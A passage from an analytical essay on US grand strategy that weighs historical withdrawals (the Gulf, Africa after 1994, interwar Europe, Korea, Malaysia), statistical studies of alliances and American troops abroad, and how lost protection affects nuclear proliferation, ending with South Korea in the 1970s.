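The United States took over part of Britain's role. Defense Priorities' *A plan for US withdrawal from the Middle East* treats the British exit as the best historical analogy for an American one, and notes that Britain transferred its naval facility in Bahrain to the United States in 1971. For the rest of that role, Washington relied on the shah of Iran and the Saudi monarchy, and sold both large quantities of arms. This arrangement failed when a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979.

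Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the two countries fought until August 1988. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about a million. Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, demanded that Iran give up the three islands, but he had more important reasons for attacking. Iraq and Iran disputed the Shatt al-Arab waterway, Iran's new leaders were calling for his overthrow, and their purges had weakened the Iranian army.

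The British departure probably had little to do with the Iran–Iraq War. Britain had not been protecting the two countries from each other, and a few British ships in Bahrain would not have stopped the Iranian revolution. The United States, which had closely supported the shah, was a more important protector of Iran. The loss of American support may have contributed to the war, but Iran's new government caused that loss by breaking with Washington and holding American diplomats hostage.

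Mearsheimer and Walt consider American policy in the Gulf before 1990 a success for offshore balancing. On their account, the United States let local states check one another, built up a force that could return quickly, and helped Iraq when Iran seemed likely to dominate the region. It sent an army in 1990 because Iraq's seizure of Kuwait threatened Saudi Arabia and other oil producers. No state came to control the Gulf, and about 150 Americans died in combat in the 1991 war.

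The United States had no army on land in the Gulf region before 1990, but it fought at sea during the Iran-Iraq War, which it had meant to leave to others. In 1987 and 1988 the US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers through the Gulf to protect them from Iran. In those two years an Iraqi missile killed 37 American sailors, American forces sank several Iranian vessels, and an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

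Kuwait is the most useful comparison in the Gulf. When Iraq claimed the newly independent country in 1961, Britain landed several thousand troops within days and Iraq did not invade, though historians doubt that it had intended to. Britain's promise to defend Kuwait lapsed in 1971. Iraqi troops seized a Kuwaiti border post in March 1973 but soon left under pressure from other Arab governments. In August 1990 Iraq took the whole country, which had no formal guarantee from anyone.

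According to Monteiro, Saddam was convinced that the United States would not oppose his invasion of Kuwait, and even American leaders did not know at first whether they would. British prime minister Margaret Thatcher reportedly persuaded President George H. W. Bush to act. Saddam gambled on an unclear American position and lost. He also had economic motives, since Iraq owed huge debts from its war with Iran, some of them to Kuwait, and accused Kuwait of pushing down the price of oil. Ashford (2018) considers his reasons for invading still unclear.

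Monteiro uses the Gulf War to illustrate the dangers of defensive dominance. Brands and Feaver (2016), in *Should America Retrench*, an exchange with Mearsheimer and Walt in Foreign Affairs, use it to illustrate the dangers of offshore balancing. They write that the strategy has succeeded only if the Second World War, the Korean War, the Gulf War and the rise of the Islamic State were acceptable consequences of staying offshore. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because American policy changed during the crisis. The United States had not clearly promised to defend Kuwait before the invasion, but decided to defend it afterwards. A clear policy of either defending Kuwait or staying out might have avoided an American war, but only a clear promise of defence could have protected the Kuwaitis.

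Brands and Feaver also argue that the United States could not have moved so much force to the Gulf so quickly without its troops in Europe and its bases there, which offshore balancers want to close. The coalition waited more than five months before attacking, so a slower build-up might still have freed Kuwait, but it would have been much riskier if Iraq had driven on into Saudi Arabia.

Both outside powers returned to the Gulf. Britain sent about 50,000 troops to the 1991 Gulf War and opened a permanent naval base in Bahrain in 2018. The United States kept air and ground forces in Saudi Arabia after 1991 to contain Iraq and Iran at the same time. Mearsheimer and Walt call this a mistake and think the United States should have moved its forces back offshore and let Iraq and Iran balance each other.

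### Africa after 1994

American troops landed in Somalia in December 1992 to protect food deliveries during a famine and civil war. Somali militiamen killed 18 American soldiers in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, and nearly all American forces had left by the end of March 1994. Monteiro dates the American disengagement from Africa to this departure.

In 1994 the United States withdrew from its relief mission in Somalia, and for several years it was much less willing to send troops to other countries. It had not been upholding borders across Africa, so no African government lost an American promise of defence that year. Even so, two very large wars began in 1998, one between Eritrea and Ethiopia and the other in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

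The first war was between Eritrea and Ethiopia, which fought from May 1998 to June 2000, partly from trenches, over the small town of Badme and other parts of their border. Common estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 100,000, though official figures are lower.

The Second Congo War began in August 1998, soon after President Laurent-Désiré Kabila ordered out the Rwandan troops who had helped bring him to power. Rwanda, Uganda and Burundi fought alongside rebels against his government. Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent troops to defend it, and Chad joined them for a time. Most of the foreign troops had left by the end of 2002, and a transitional government took office in 2003.

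The International Rescue Committee estimated that 5.4 million more people than normal died in the Democratic Republic of Congo between August 1998 and April 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Researchers at the Human Security Report Project argued that the true figure was much lower, because the estimate assumed too low a peacetime death rate. By either account, no war since 1990 has had a clearly higher death toll.

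The wars in Africa after 1994 appear to fit Monteiro's prediction that minor powers will fight each other in a region the unipole has left. One of these wars involved seven or more armies. Monteiro does not use them as evidence because, he argues, there is no record to test without a global American withdrawal. That is a good reason not to test whether disengagement brings the unipole peace, but a weaker reason to ignore what happens inside a region it leaves. If each such region works as a small system of its own, Africa after 1994 should provide some evidence about whether minor powers fight more once the unipole is gone.

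These two wars are weaker evidence about the effects of disengagement than their death tolls might suggest, because an American presence would probably not have removed the main causes of either. Eritrea had become independent from Ethiopia in 1993 without an agreed border. The two governments, which had been allies as rebel movements, then quarrelled over trade and Eritrea's new currency. Both were on good terms with Washington, which saw them as partners against Sudan. American officials began mediating within weeks of the first fighting and helped arrange a pause in air raids, but the war continued for two years. American troops along the border might have done more, but the United States had never used troops to protect an African border.

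The fighting in Congo had causes that no American withdrawal directly created. Many of the people who carried out the 1994 genocide in Rwanda had fled across the border, and Rwanda's new government wanted to destroy them. The Congolese state was too weak to control its eastern provinces, and several of the armies that entered the country profited from its minerals.

The American withdrawal from Somalia was, however, indirectly linked to the genocide in Rwanda, which began about two weeks later. The Clinton administration, anxious to avoid another battle like the one in Mogadishu, did not try to stop the killing, and at least half a million people died. An early intervention might have saved many of them and reduced the later flight of killers and refugees into Congo. Intervening would have meant stopping a massacre inside one country, which is very different from guaranteeing its borders.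 Mearsheimer and Walt say that halting genocides is not a goal of offshore balancing, though they would allow an intervention where the need was clear and success likely.

The end of the Cold War contributed more to both conflicts than the departure from Somalia did. In 1978 American transport planes supported French and Belgian troops who helped defeat rebels invading Congo, then called Zaire. By the early 1990s Washington had largely abandoned the country's dictator, Mobutu Sese Seko, and in 1996–97 rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda overthrew him in about seven months. Ethiopia's government had relied on the Soviet Union, which cut off military support shortly before rebels took power in 1991. The rebels' victory opened the way to Eritrean independence. In both cases, a government that had relied on foreign help against rebels fell, and the victors later fought one another. Monteiro's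 account of withdrawal concerns protection against other states, so it leaves out much of this.

Africa had also seen wars between states before 1994, despite the involvement of both superpowers. Somalia invaded Ethiopia in 1977, and the Soviet Union and the United States armed opposite sides of that conflict at different times. Uganda invaded Tanzania in 1978, and the war that followed brought down the Ugandan government.

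In their reply to Brands and Feaver, Mearsheimer and Walt argue that anyone who believes American power guarantees peace should have wanted the United States to intervene in the Congo wars, the Iran–Iraq War and every war between Israel and its neighbours. They have a point about Africa, where preventing the wars of 1998 would have taken a far larger commitment than the one the United States gave up in 1994.

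The United States stayed out of the fighting in both wars. It returned to the continent mainly because of terrorism, setting up a base in Djibouti after the September 2001 attacks and launching air strikes in Somalia from 2007. The African record supports the view that an outside power can avoid even very large regional wars if it has few interests or allies in the region.

### Europe after 1919

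At the end of the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson promised that the United States would join the League of Nations, whose members were to protect one another's territory, and would come to France's aid if Germany attacked. France dropped its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany and accepted the promise of aid, along with a matching one from Britain.

The Senate rejected the peace treaty, which included the League, in November 1919 and again in March 1920. It never voted on the guarantee to France. Britain's promise depended on the American one, so it lapsed as well. The last American troops left the Rhineland in early 1923. The United States had cancelled a guarantee that France was counting on, though it had never been in force.

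France looked for substitutes. It made alliances with Poland in 1921 and Czechoslovakia in 1924, and in 1923 it occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial area, to force payment of war reparations. In 1925 Britain and Italy agreed to guarantee Germany's borders with France and Belgium, but nobody guaranteed its eastern borders. The United States remained involved in Europe economically, with American banks lending Germany large sums. The late 1920s were fairly calm. War came almost twenty years after the Senate votes, following the Great Depression, Hitler's rise to power and German rearmament.

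Brands and Feaver describe American policy between the world wars as a failed attempt at offshore balancing. The United States relied on other governments to keep the balance of power in Europe and East Asia, and then had to fight in both places. By their count, the fighting killed more than 400,000 Americans and cost the equivalent of $4.1 trillion.

Mearsheimer and Walt doubt that American engagement would have made much difference. In their original article, they say the opposite view is hard to reconcile with Hitler's "unshakable desire for war". In their reply, they add that even a very large American force would probably not have calmed a continent where Germany and the Soviet Union distrusted each other so much. Such a force would also have put American soldiers in the war from the first day.

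Their argument is more convincing for 1939 than for the years before it. Hitler wanted a war, but he needed the means to fight one, and Germany was weak when he started taking risks. In March 1936 he sent troops into the Rhineland, where the Treaty of Versailles banned German forces. The French army was still much stronger, but the French government would not act without British support. If Britain and the United States had been bound to defend France since 1919, France might have acted. The move also let Germany fortify the frontier, which made it harder for France to help its eastern allies.

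An American guarantee to France in 1919 would not have been enough on its own, however. The US Army had fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939, and few American voters in the 1930s wanted to fight in Europe again. A France confident of American help might also have treated Germany more harshly in the 1920s and made it more resentful. The American refusal probably made German expansion easier, but the Second World War had too many other causes for anyone to say that a guarantee would have prevented it.

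### Korea, 1949–50

The United States withdrew its combat troops from South Korea in 1949 and left only about 500 military advisers. In January 1950 the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described an American defence line in the Pacific that did not include Korea. North Korea invaded the south that June.

American forces returned within days. About 36,000 Americans died in the war that followed, according to Brands and Feaver, who believe the North attacked partly because of the withdrawal. Stalin had turned down earlier North Korean requests to attack, but he changed his mind after the communists won the Chinese civil war and the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. American policy had also given him grounds to think that the United States would stay away.

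Korea is the closest of these cases to the misjudgement described earlier, in which an attacker wrongly believes that a guarantor has gone for good. Mearsheimer and Walt argue that a large American presence in East Asia did not keep the United States out of the Korean War. But the American troops were in Japan, and almost none were left in South Korea when the North invaded. The United States has kept forces in South Korea since the war, and the North has not invaded again.

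### Britain makes way for the United States

Britain had been the strongest naval power in the Western Hemisphere for most of the nineteenth century. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit the border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration. Britain refused at first, then agreed. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over any canal through Central America. By 1906 it had greatly reduced its Caribbean naval squadron and withdrawn its last army garrisons from Canada, although it kept its colonies.

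British leaders had good reasons to accept this. Germany was building a large battle fleet close to Britain, and the British doubted they could defend Canada against the United States. They also did not expect the Americans to threaten Britain itself.

*The Wisdom of Retrenchment* (Foreign Affairs, 2011) argues that a prudent reduction in commitments does not lead to chaos abroad. Britain's experience in the Americas supports this, at least from the British side. Britain avoided a war with the United States, gained an ally that fought alongside it in 1917 and 1941, and did not have to send its forces back to restore order.

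This peace was harder on the region's smaller countries. With no other great power nearby, the United States could intervene as it liked. American troops were in Nicaragua for most of the period from 1912 to 1933, and occupied Haiti from 1915 to 1934 and the Dominican Republic from 1916 to 1924. This is close to what Monteiro expects in a region with one dominant state. A similar handover in East Asia might also avoid a great war, but China's neighbours would have reason to worry about how much independence they would keep.

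### Malaysia and Singapore

Britain's departure from Southeast Asia is a better example of a withdrawal that left small states secure. Between 1963 and 1966 Indonesia waged an undeclared war, known as Confrontation, against the new federation of Malaysia. Britain sent tens of thousands of troops to defend Malaysia. After the Indonesian army pushed aside President Sukarno, General Suharto's new government made peace in August 1966.

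Britain timed its cuts to follow the end of Confrontation. In March 1966 the government told Parliament that it would aim to reduce its Far Eastern forces once the conflict was over (Hansard 1966). By 1968, about 31,000 men had come home from the Far East and Middle East (Hansard 1968). Britain had planned to leave Malaysia and Singapore by the mid-1970s, but in January 1968 Wilson brought the date forward to the end of 1971.

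As Britain planned its withdrawal, Wilson offered to help Malaysia and Singapore set up a joint air defence system and train people to run it, and to discuss economic aid, according to Hansard. In 1971 Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Malaysia and Singapore formed the Five Power Defence Arrangements, which require them to consult one another if someone attacks or threatens Malaysia or Singapore but do not oblige any of them to fight. Wilson's successor kept a small British force in the area until the mid-1970s.

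The local states made their own preparations. Singapore introduced conscription in 1967 and built armed forces that were strong for a country of its size. In the same year Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which gave their leaders regular contact and a reason to keep disputes quiet. None of the five has since fought a war against another.

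The arrangements may have contributed to this, but Indonesia's change of government probably mattered more. Suharto wanted foreign investment, feared communism, and had no interest in breaking up Malaysia. Southeast Asia also still had its strongest outside power, the United States, which was fighting in Vietnam when Wilson made his announcement and kept large bases in the Philippines until the early 1990s.

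East Timor was a Portuguese colony that shared an island with Indonesian territory. Portugal's government fell in 1974, and Portuguese officials left the colony's capital in August 1975, during a brief civil war there. Indonesia invaded that December and occupied East Timor until 1999. The occupation caused at least 100,000 deaths.

Suharto was in power throughout both cases, so his character alone cannot explain the difference. Malaysia and Singapore were established states with armies and foreign friends. East Timor had almost none of these advantages, and Suharto feared that left-wing leaders would control it. A powerful outsider's presence in a region does little for a small country that the outsider does not want to protect. The United States supplied much of Indonesia's military equipment and did not object to the invasion.

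### What the departures have in common

| Departure | Main replacement | Local state wanting change | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain from the Americas, about 1900 | United States | United States | No great-power war, but many American interventions |
| United States from European security, 1919–20 | French alliances and a limited British guarantee | Germany, above all after 1933 | War in 1939 |
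| United States from South Korea, 1949 | A small South Korean army | North Korea | War within a year |
| Britain from the Gulf, 1971 | Iran, Saudi Arabia and a small American force | Iran, later Iraq | Island seizures, then larger wars with other causes too |
| Britain from Malaysia and Singapore, 1971 | Local forces and the five-power arrangements | None willing to fight | Peace |
| Portugal from East Timor, 1975 | None | Indonesia | Invasion within months |
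| United States from Somalia, 1994 | None of comparable strength | Several, for mainly local reasons | Two large African wars from 1998 |

Withdrawals did most harm where a stronger neighbour already had ambitions there and local defences were poor. The link between withdrawal and war is clearest where an attack came soon afterwards, as in Korea, East Timor and the Gulf islands. In interwar Europe and the later Gulf wars, revolutions, economic crises and new leaders came between the withdrawal and the fighting, so the withdrawal can explain only part of what happened.

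The cases are not a fair sample, because governments choose when to leave. Britain left Malaysia after the main threat had gone, which makes withdrawal look safer than it might be elsewhere. The United States left Somalia because the country was already violent, which could make withdrawal look more dangerous. Famous examples also tend to be departures that ended in disaster, since historians write less about places where nothing happened.

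In none of these cases did the world's only great power withdraw from every region outside its own. There were several great powers in 1900 and 1919, and two between the late 1940s and the 1980s. The United States was the only great power in 1994, but it was leaving only Africa. In the Americas and the Gulf, Britain could hand over part or all of its role to the United States. A sole great power would have no such successor, so the peaceful British departures are a poor guide to what would follow its withdrawal.

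## What do statistical studies say about alliances, troops abroad and war?

Individual cases can show how a withdrawal might lead to war, but not how often it does. Statistical studies compare thousands of pairs of states over many decades. Because researchers cannot observe a worldwide withdrawal, they ask narrower questions: whether alliances deter attacks, whether American troops keep the peace around them, and how declining great powers fare when they cut their commitments.

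Wars are too rare for most statistical studies of alliances and troops abroad to rely on them alone. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Army by the RAND research institute, lists every pair of states that could realistically have fought in each year from 1950 to 2010, counting each state in turn as the possible attacker. Only 115 of the resulting 66,602 observations, or 0.17 percent, involved a war. Researchers therefore also count militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These occurred in 2,003 of the observations, or 3 percent. Disputes provide more data, but a policy that prevents wars may not prevent threats, and could even provoke them.

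### Do defence pacts deter attacks?

Jesse Johnson and Ashley Leeds studied defence pacts, in which states promise to fight for one another if attacked, across the world from 1816 to 2001. States with these pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to a summary from the researchers' university, *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011).

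If Johnson and Leeds are right, protection does not make allies reckless often enough to show up in the averages. The main weakness of their study is that governments choose their allies, so states with pacts may differ from states without them in ways that also affect how often they are attacked.

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, tried to reduce this problem by comparing states with their own past. They divided the record into ten-year periods and counted conflicts before and after the fifth year, when some of the states formed an alliance. They found no consistent sign that new alliances prevented conflict. Before the nuclear age, disputes and wars tended to become more common after an alliance formed, but this pattern mostly disappeared after 1945. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* (2015) concluded that governments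 should judge alliances by their other benefits.

Comparing countries before and after they sign an alliance can mislead, because governments often sign alliances when they see a war coming. Britain signed a mutual assistance pact with Poland on 25 August 1939, a week before Germany invaded. The pact failed to deter Hitler, but it did not create the threat of war, which was why Britain signed it.

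The ten-year periods also leave out most of the life of a long alliance. NATO was founded in 1949, so a period centred on its founding ends in 1954. The first five years of an alliance are a poor guide to what would happen if the United States withdrew a guarantee after seventy years.

In their reply, *Theory, data, and deterrence*, Leeds and Johnson showed that their result survived many of their critics' changes to the research design. A later article, *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, reanalysed both teams' data using a formal model. It reports suggestive evidence that alliances deter when the two sides have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and provoke only when there is no such history.

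If that is right, the effect of a withdrawal depends on which alliances end and which replace them. The American pact with South Korea is aimed at an old enemy, so it is the kind that deters. New pacts among states that have never fought the country they are aimed at could be the kind that provokes. Some of the local balancing that Monteiro expects after a withdrawal might then add to the danger.

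### Why troops can look more dangerous than they are

The United States tends to send troops where it fears a war. Because of this selection problem, a simple comparison of countries with and without American troops can make the troops appear to cause wars even if they prevent them.

Suppose there are 500 countries, 100 in dangerous regions and 400 in quiet ones. Without American troops, a country in a dangerous region has a 20 percent chance of war over a decade, and a country in a quiet region has a 1 percent chance. American troops halve the risk wherever they go, and the United States sends them to 80 of the countries in dangerous regions.

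| Places | Number | Wars in a decade | Share with a war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous, with troops | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| Dangerous, without troops | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Quiet, without troops | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| All places without troops | 420 | 8 | 1.9% |

War is about five times as common in places with troops (10 percent) as in places without them (1.9 percent). Yet the 80 places with troops had eight wars and would have had 16 without them, so the troops prevented eight. Only a comparison of dangerous places with and without troops shows this effect.

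That comparison requires a good measure of danger. Frederick and colleagues estimated how likely each country was to host a large American force, based on its wealth, its alliance with the United States and the threats it faced, and weighted their data accordingly. They left out forces already in combat. They also compared each year's disputes with the previous year's troop numbers, so that troops rushed to a crisis would not seem to have caused it. These steps help, but American officials also act on intelligence and private fears that no dataset contains.

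Selection can also make troops seem more effective than they are. The small Western garrison in West Berlin is the standard example of a tripwire, a force too weak to stop an attack but whose deaths would bring its government into the war. According to War on the Rocks' *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, declassified archives indicate that Moscow never intended to attack the city. If so, counting the garrison as a successful deterrent credits it with preventing an attack that Moscow had not planned.

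### What American troops seem to do

In another RAND study, *U.S. Presence and the Incidence of Conflict*, O'Mahony, Priebe and colleagues used the number of American troops in each country to predict conflicts since the Second World War. Where more American troops were stationed nearby, wars between states were less likely and American allies started fewer disputes, but threats and shows of force were more likely. When a country hosted many American troops, potential adversaries of the United States also started more serious disputes, though these fell short of war.

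John Glaser of the Cato Institute, which favours restraint, saw this as partial support for the view that bases can undermine peace. He attributes the scarcity of wars to strong defences, trade and changing norms, and thinks bases encourage "reckless driving" by allies. The extra disputes fit that view, but the lower risk of war does not, nor does the finding that allies near American troops start fewer disputes.

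The United States itself started more disputes where it had troops. That fits Monteiro's argument that dominance leads a sole superpower into conflicts of its own, but O'Mahony and colleagues note that the United States may have placed its troops near states it expected to fight. They also warn that effects in particular cases could be "idiosyncratic to specific contexts or state pairs", in a passage that Code and Dagger's *A Big Question* quotes.

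Simple troop counts give a clerk the same weight as a member of a tank crew. Frederick and colleagues improved on this by sorting American forces into types. Heavy ground forces include tanks, mechanised infantry and artillery, while light ones are mainly light infantry and airborne troops. In their data, "nearby" forces are those in other countries, weighted less the longer they would take to arrive.

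| American forces | Threats and shows of force | Use of force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy ground forces nearby | No reliable link | Fewer |
| Heavy ground forces in the country | More, on weak evidence | Fewer |
| Light ground forces in the country | More | More, on weaker evidence |
| Separate air defence units | Fewer | No clear link |
| Fighter aircraft nearby | Fewer, on moderate evidence | More, on moderate evidence |
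| Aircraft carriers nearby | No clear link | No clear link |

Heavy ground forces were the only type of force whose presence nearby was convincingly linked to fewer wars. In the data, a state had about a 3 percent chance of using force against another in a given year, and roughly half that chance where the heavy forces nearby were equivalent to about 100,000 troops. One explanation is that tanks are expensive and slow to move, so placing them near an ally shows a commitment that a visiting aircraft carrier does not. Another is that carriers and aircraft move too often for yearly data to capture their effect.

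The results for troops inside a country depend heavily on a few hosts. Japan has long had many light American troops, and North Korea and the Soviet Union or Russia have often threatened it. When the researchers allowed for Japan's unusual record, the link between light forces and disputes disappeared. The effect of heavy forces came largely from Cold War West Germany. The extra low-level disputes around these forces came from Kosovo, where American troops were stationed before it declared independence from Serbia.

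The result for nearby heavy forces holds more widely and is the best evidence that American troops deter attacks, but it is weakest for the states those troops exist to deter. When the researchers reran the analysis using only the possible attackers whose alliances were most unlike America's, a rough proxy for those states, nearby heavy forces had no statistically clear effect on the use of force. This version had only 3,229 observations, against 42,559 in the main one, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

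The study also tried to measure withdrawals by the year-to-year percentage change in American forces. According to its summary, reductions in nearby heavy forces made conflict more likely at every level, but the study found no effect from changes in forces inside the country. The detailed table for these results repeats the numbers from a different analysis, so readers cannot tell how large or how certain the effect of a withdrawal was.

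In a separate study, RAND researchers examined economic coercion, political subversion and military intimidation by hostile governments. They found that American forces could either deter or provoke these acts, depending on how close, capable and continuous their presence was.

### Can forces return in time?

Offshore balancers would replace permanent bases with forces that return in an emergency. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2020) made a similar argument after Congress voted against troop cuts in Europe. It cited research showing that permanent deployments did little to deter aggression, but that moving aircraft carriers, marines at sea, or large ground and air forces towards a crisis was effective.

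Frederick and colleagues disagree about permanent heavy forces, but their evidence on emergency deployments supports the same conclusion. They examined 259 crises between states since the Second World War. In 21, the United States sent forces to support the threatened side before serious fighting began. About two-thirds of all crises escalated to major clashes or war, compared with just over a quarter of those in which the United States sent forces. No crisis escalated after ground forces arrived.

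Part of this difference may come from how deployments were counted. Only forces that arrived before major fighting qualify, so a crisis that escalates to major fighting immediately is always recorded as having no deployment. This rule excludes the American troops who landed in South Korea days after the 1950 invasion.

Suppose 90 crises occur and 30 of them escalate on the first day. Half of the other 60 escalate later, whatever the United States does. If it sends troops to 20 of those 60, ten of the 20 escalate, or 50 percent. Among the 70 crises without troops, 50 escalate, or 71 percent. The deployments look useful even though they changed nothing. The gap in the real data is larger than this one, so the troops probably did help, but 21 cases are too few to estimate how much.

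The threatened states were no more likely to get what they wanted from a crisis when American forces came. This matters if an aggressor quickly seizes a small territory, because forces that arrive afterward may stop the war from spreading without getting the territory back.

Ground forces also generally went to places where the United States already had bases and supplies. When Iraqi troops moved towards Kuwait in October 1994, the United States could reinforce a presence it had kept in the Gulf since the 1991 war. Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government feared ground troops most, because air strikes alone could not overthrow it. Without its Gulf bases, the United States would have needed longer to send those troops. Emergency deployments therefore succeeded partly because of the permanent presence that offshore balancers want to end.

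### How declining great powers have fared

Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, who also argued for retrenchment in *Foreign Affairs*, studied withdrawal more directly. Their 2011 article *Graceful Decline?* examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of the largest economies. They counted between 11 and 15 cases in which the state cut its commitments or military spending. The state later regained its rank in six of the 15 and in none of the other three. They concluded that cutting back did not usually invite attack. Their 2018 book *Twilight of the Titans* reached a similar conclusion from a revised set of cases.

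The comparison of recoveries is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the six recoveries had been spread at random among the 18 states, there would still be a 27 percent chance that all six would be among the 15 that cut back. States that cut back in good time may also have had more capable governments, which could have helped them recover in other ways.

Kyle Haynes, a critic of the 2011 article, argued in later work that declining powers tend to withdraw from a region when a suitable state can take over. If he is right, most past withdrawals were easier than a worldwide American withdrawal would be.

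MacDonald and Parent mainly asked what happened to the state that withdrew. By that standard, Britain's departure from the Gulf went well, even though Ras al Khaimah lost the Tunbs. Their findings support Monteiro's expectation that a withdrawing state can stay fairly safe, but do little to test his expectations for the regions it leaves. Also, none of the declining powers they studied was the world's only great power.

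### From one commitment to all of them

All the results about troops come from years in which the United States had large forces abroad. When American troops left one country, neighbouring countries often still had American bases, and an attacker still had to consider that those forces might intervene. A complete withdrawal would remove all of these forces, and the data since 1950 used in statistical models include no such case.

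The main estimate by Frederick and colleagues shows how much this could matter. In their model, what counts is the proportion by which nearby heavy forces change. Starting from the equivalent of 100,000 troops, their figures imply the following changes in the odds that one state uses force against another:

| Nearby heavy forces fall to | Change in the odds |
| --- | --- |
| 90,000 | +3% |
| 50,000 | +19% |
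| 5,000 | +113% |

The effect of a small cut would be almost impossible to detect, while a near-total cut would more than double the odds of conflict. The cut of about 5,000 troops expected in Europe in late 2026 is small, so a decade of peace after it would be weak evidence that a full departure is safe.

The last row is a projection, and the actual outcome could be better or worse. It assumes that allies behave as they do now, but an ally that loses all hope of American help has a much stronger reason to arm itself, and successful rearmament would reduce the danger. The model also counts troops without accounting for Washington's willingness to use them. If the United States cancelled its guarantees as well, its forces at home would deter less than the same number did when it was committed to fight. Withdrawing everywhere would also leave threatened states competing for the same few partners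 and weapons, and some might turn to nuclear weapons.

If the doubling is roughly right, a pair of rivals' chance of a serious dispute rises from 1.5 percent to about 3.1 percent a year. Over thirty years, if each year were independent, the chance of at least one serious dispute would rise from about 36 to 61 percent. Most such disputes end short of war. These figures are compatible with Monteiro's claim that disengagement allows conflict, but they don't support the claim that it always produces regional wars.

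## Would states that lose protection build nuclear weapons?

If the United States withdrew completely and for good, its allies would gain a reason to build nuclear weapons, because they would have to deter their neighbours alone. Minor powers that resist the United States would lose one reason to want such weapons, since they would no longer need to deter it.

Iran belongs to the first group, as Iraq and Libya once did. Monteiro lists several reasons why Iran stepped up its nuclear programme after the Cold War, including a new supreme leader and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, but considers the larger American presence in the region after 1991 the most important. Cuba and Venezuela would gain little from a withdrawal, since the United States cannot leave its own region.

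The second group includes Japan, South Korea, Germany and Poland, which all have American guarantees. It also includes Taiwan, although the United States only supplies it with arms and is deliberately vague about whether it would help defend the island.

Withdrawal's effects on allies and enemies are unlikely to cancel out. An ally can lose confidence in a guarantee overnight, while an enemy may need years to believe that the Americans will not return. Withdrawal would also come too late to change some decisions. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and South Korea would still face them after the Americans left. Iran would still have reason to fear Israel, but not American air strikes on its nuclear sites. Withdrawal could therefore reduce Iran's desire for a bomb while making it easier for Iran to build one.

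### Wanting a bomb and being able to build one

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and more than a dozen others started programmes with a military side but never finished them. In their 2014 article *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs explain this by separating willingness from opportunity. A state is willing to build a bomb if it faces a grave threat and no ally reliably protects it from that threat. It has the opportunity if its enemies would be deterred from attacking before the weapon is ready, either because the state is strong or because a powerful ally might fight for it.

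*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) expands the theory into a book. It argues that a fully reliable ally removes a state's wish for a bomb, but that a only fairly reliable one may leave the wish in place while shielding the programme from attack. Debs and Monteiro think this happened in Pakistan in the 1980s, when the country had some American protection but doubted that it would last.

A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how a withdrawal could change both sides' choices. The chance that the protector would fight is *r*. A bomb adds 8 to the safety of an unprotected state, and 8 × (1 − *r*) to that of a protected one. The state loses 2 by running the programme, so it wants a bomb when *r* is below 0.75. Its enemy would lose 5 if the programme succeeded. If the enemy attacks first, it loses 3 against a weak state or 6 against a strong one, plus an average of 10 × *r*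 because the protector might join in.

| Chance that the protector fights (*r*) | Value of the bomb, after costs | Enemy's cost of attacking a weak state | Weak state | Strong state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −1.2 | 12 | Does not want a bomb | Does not want a bomb |
| 0.5 | +2 | 8 | Builds one | Builds one |
| 0.1 | +5.2 | 4 | Gives up or suffers an attack | Builds one |
| 0 | +6 | 3 | Gives up or suffers an attack | Builds one |

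A weak state acquires nuclear weapons only at intermediate levels of protection, when its protector's commitment is in doubt but has not clearly ended. A strong state can build them whenever protection is low enough to make it want them. If the theory is right, a partial American withdrawal would put more states in a position to acquire nuclear weapons than a complete one, because after a complete withdrawal the weakest allies would want a bomb but could not safely build it.

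According to the theory, a protector can also stop an ally from building a bomb by offering more protection or by threatening to withdraw what it already gives. Debs and Monteiro argue that threats work only on weak allies, since a strong one could finish the bomb without protection. A unipole that has left completely can no longer use either method.

They report that no state has acquired the bomb without facing a serious threat, and that no weak state without a nuclear-armed protector has ever succeeded. The pattern is striking, but it depends on judgements that are easier to make in hindsight. North Korea was far weaker than the United States and, they say, had an unreliable ally in China. They explain its success by its ability to do great damage to South Korea with conventional weapons. That is probably correct, but it means that a "weak" state can count as strong enough if it can threaten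 a nearby ally of its enemy.

### South Korea in the 1970s

Of today's American allies, South Korea came closest to building a nuclear bomb in response to American withdrawal. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would keep its treaties and its nuclear umbrella, but that Asian allies should supply most of the soldiers for their own defence. This became known as the Nixon Doctrine. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two divisions in South Korea, about 20,000 of some 60,000 troops, over President Park Chung-hee's strong objections.

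Park had good reason to worry. North Korean commandos had tried to kill him in January 1968, and two days later North Korea had captured an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, without any military reprisal. The United States offered $1.5 billion to modernise his army, but in the early 1970s he still started a secret nuclear weapons programme. Its most important planned purchase was a French plant that could extract plutonium for bombs from used reactor fuel.

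American officials began examining such purchases more closely after India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and within a year they had concluded that South Korea was working on a weapon. They pressed South Korea to ratify the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose non-nuclear members promise not to build the bomb. South Korea ratified it in April 1975, the month that South Vietnam, another American partner, collapsed. In June Park told an American newspaper that his country would develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American umbrella.

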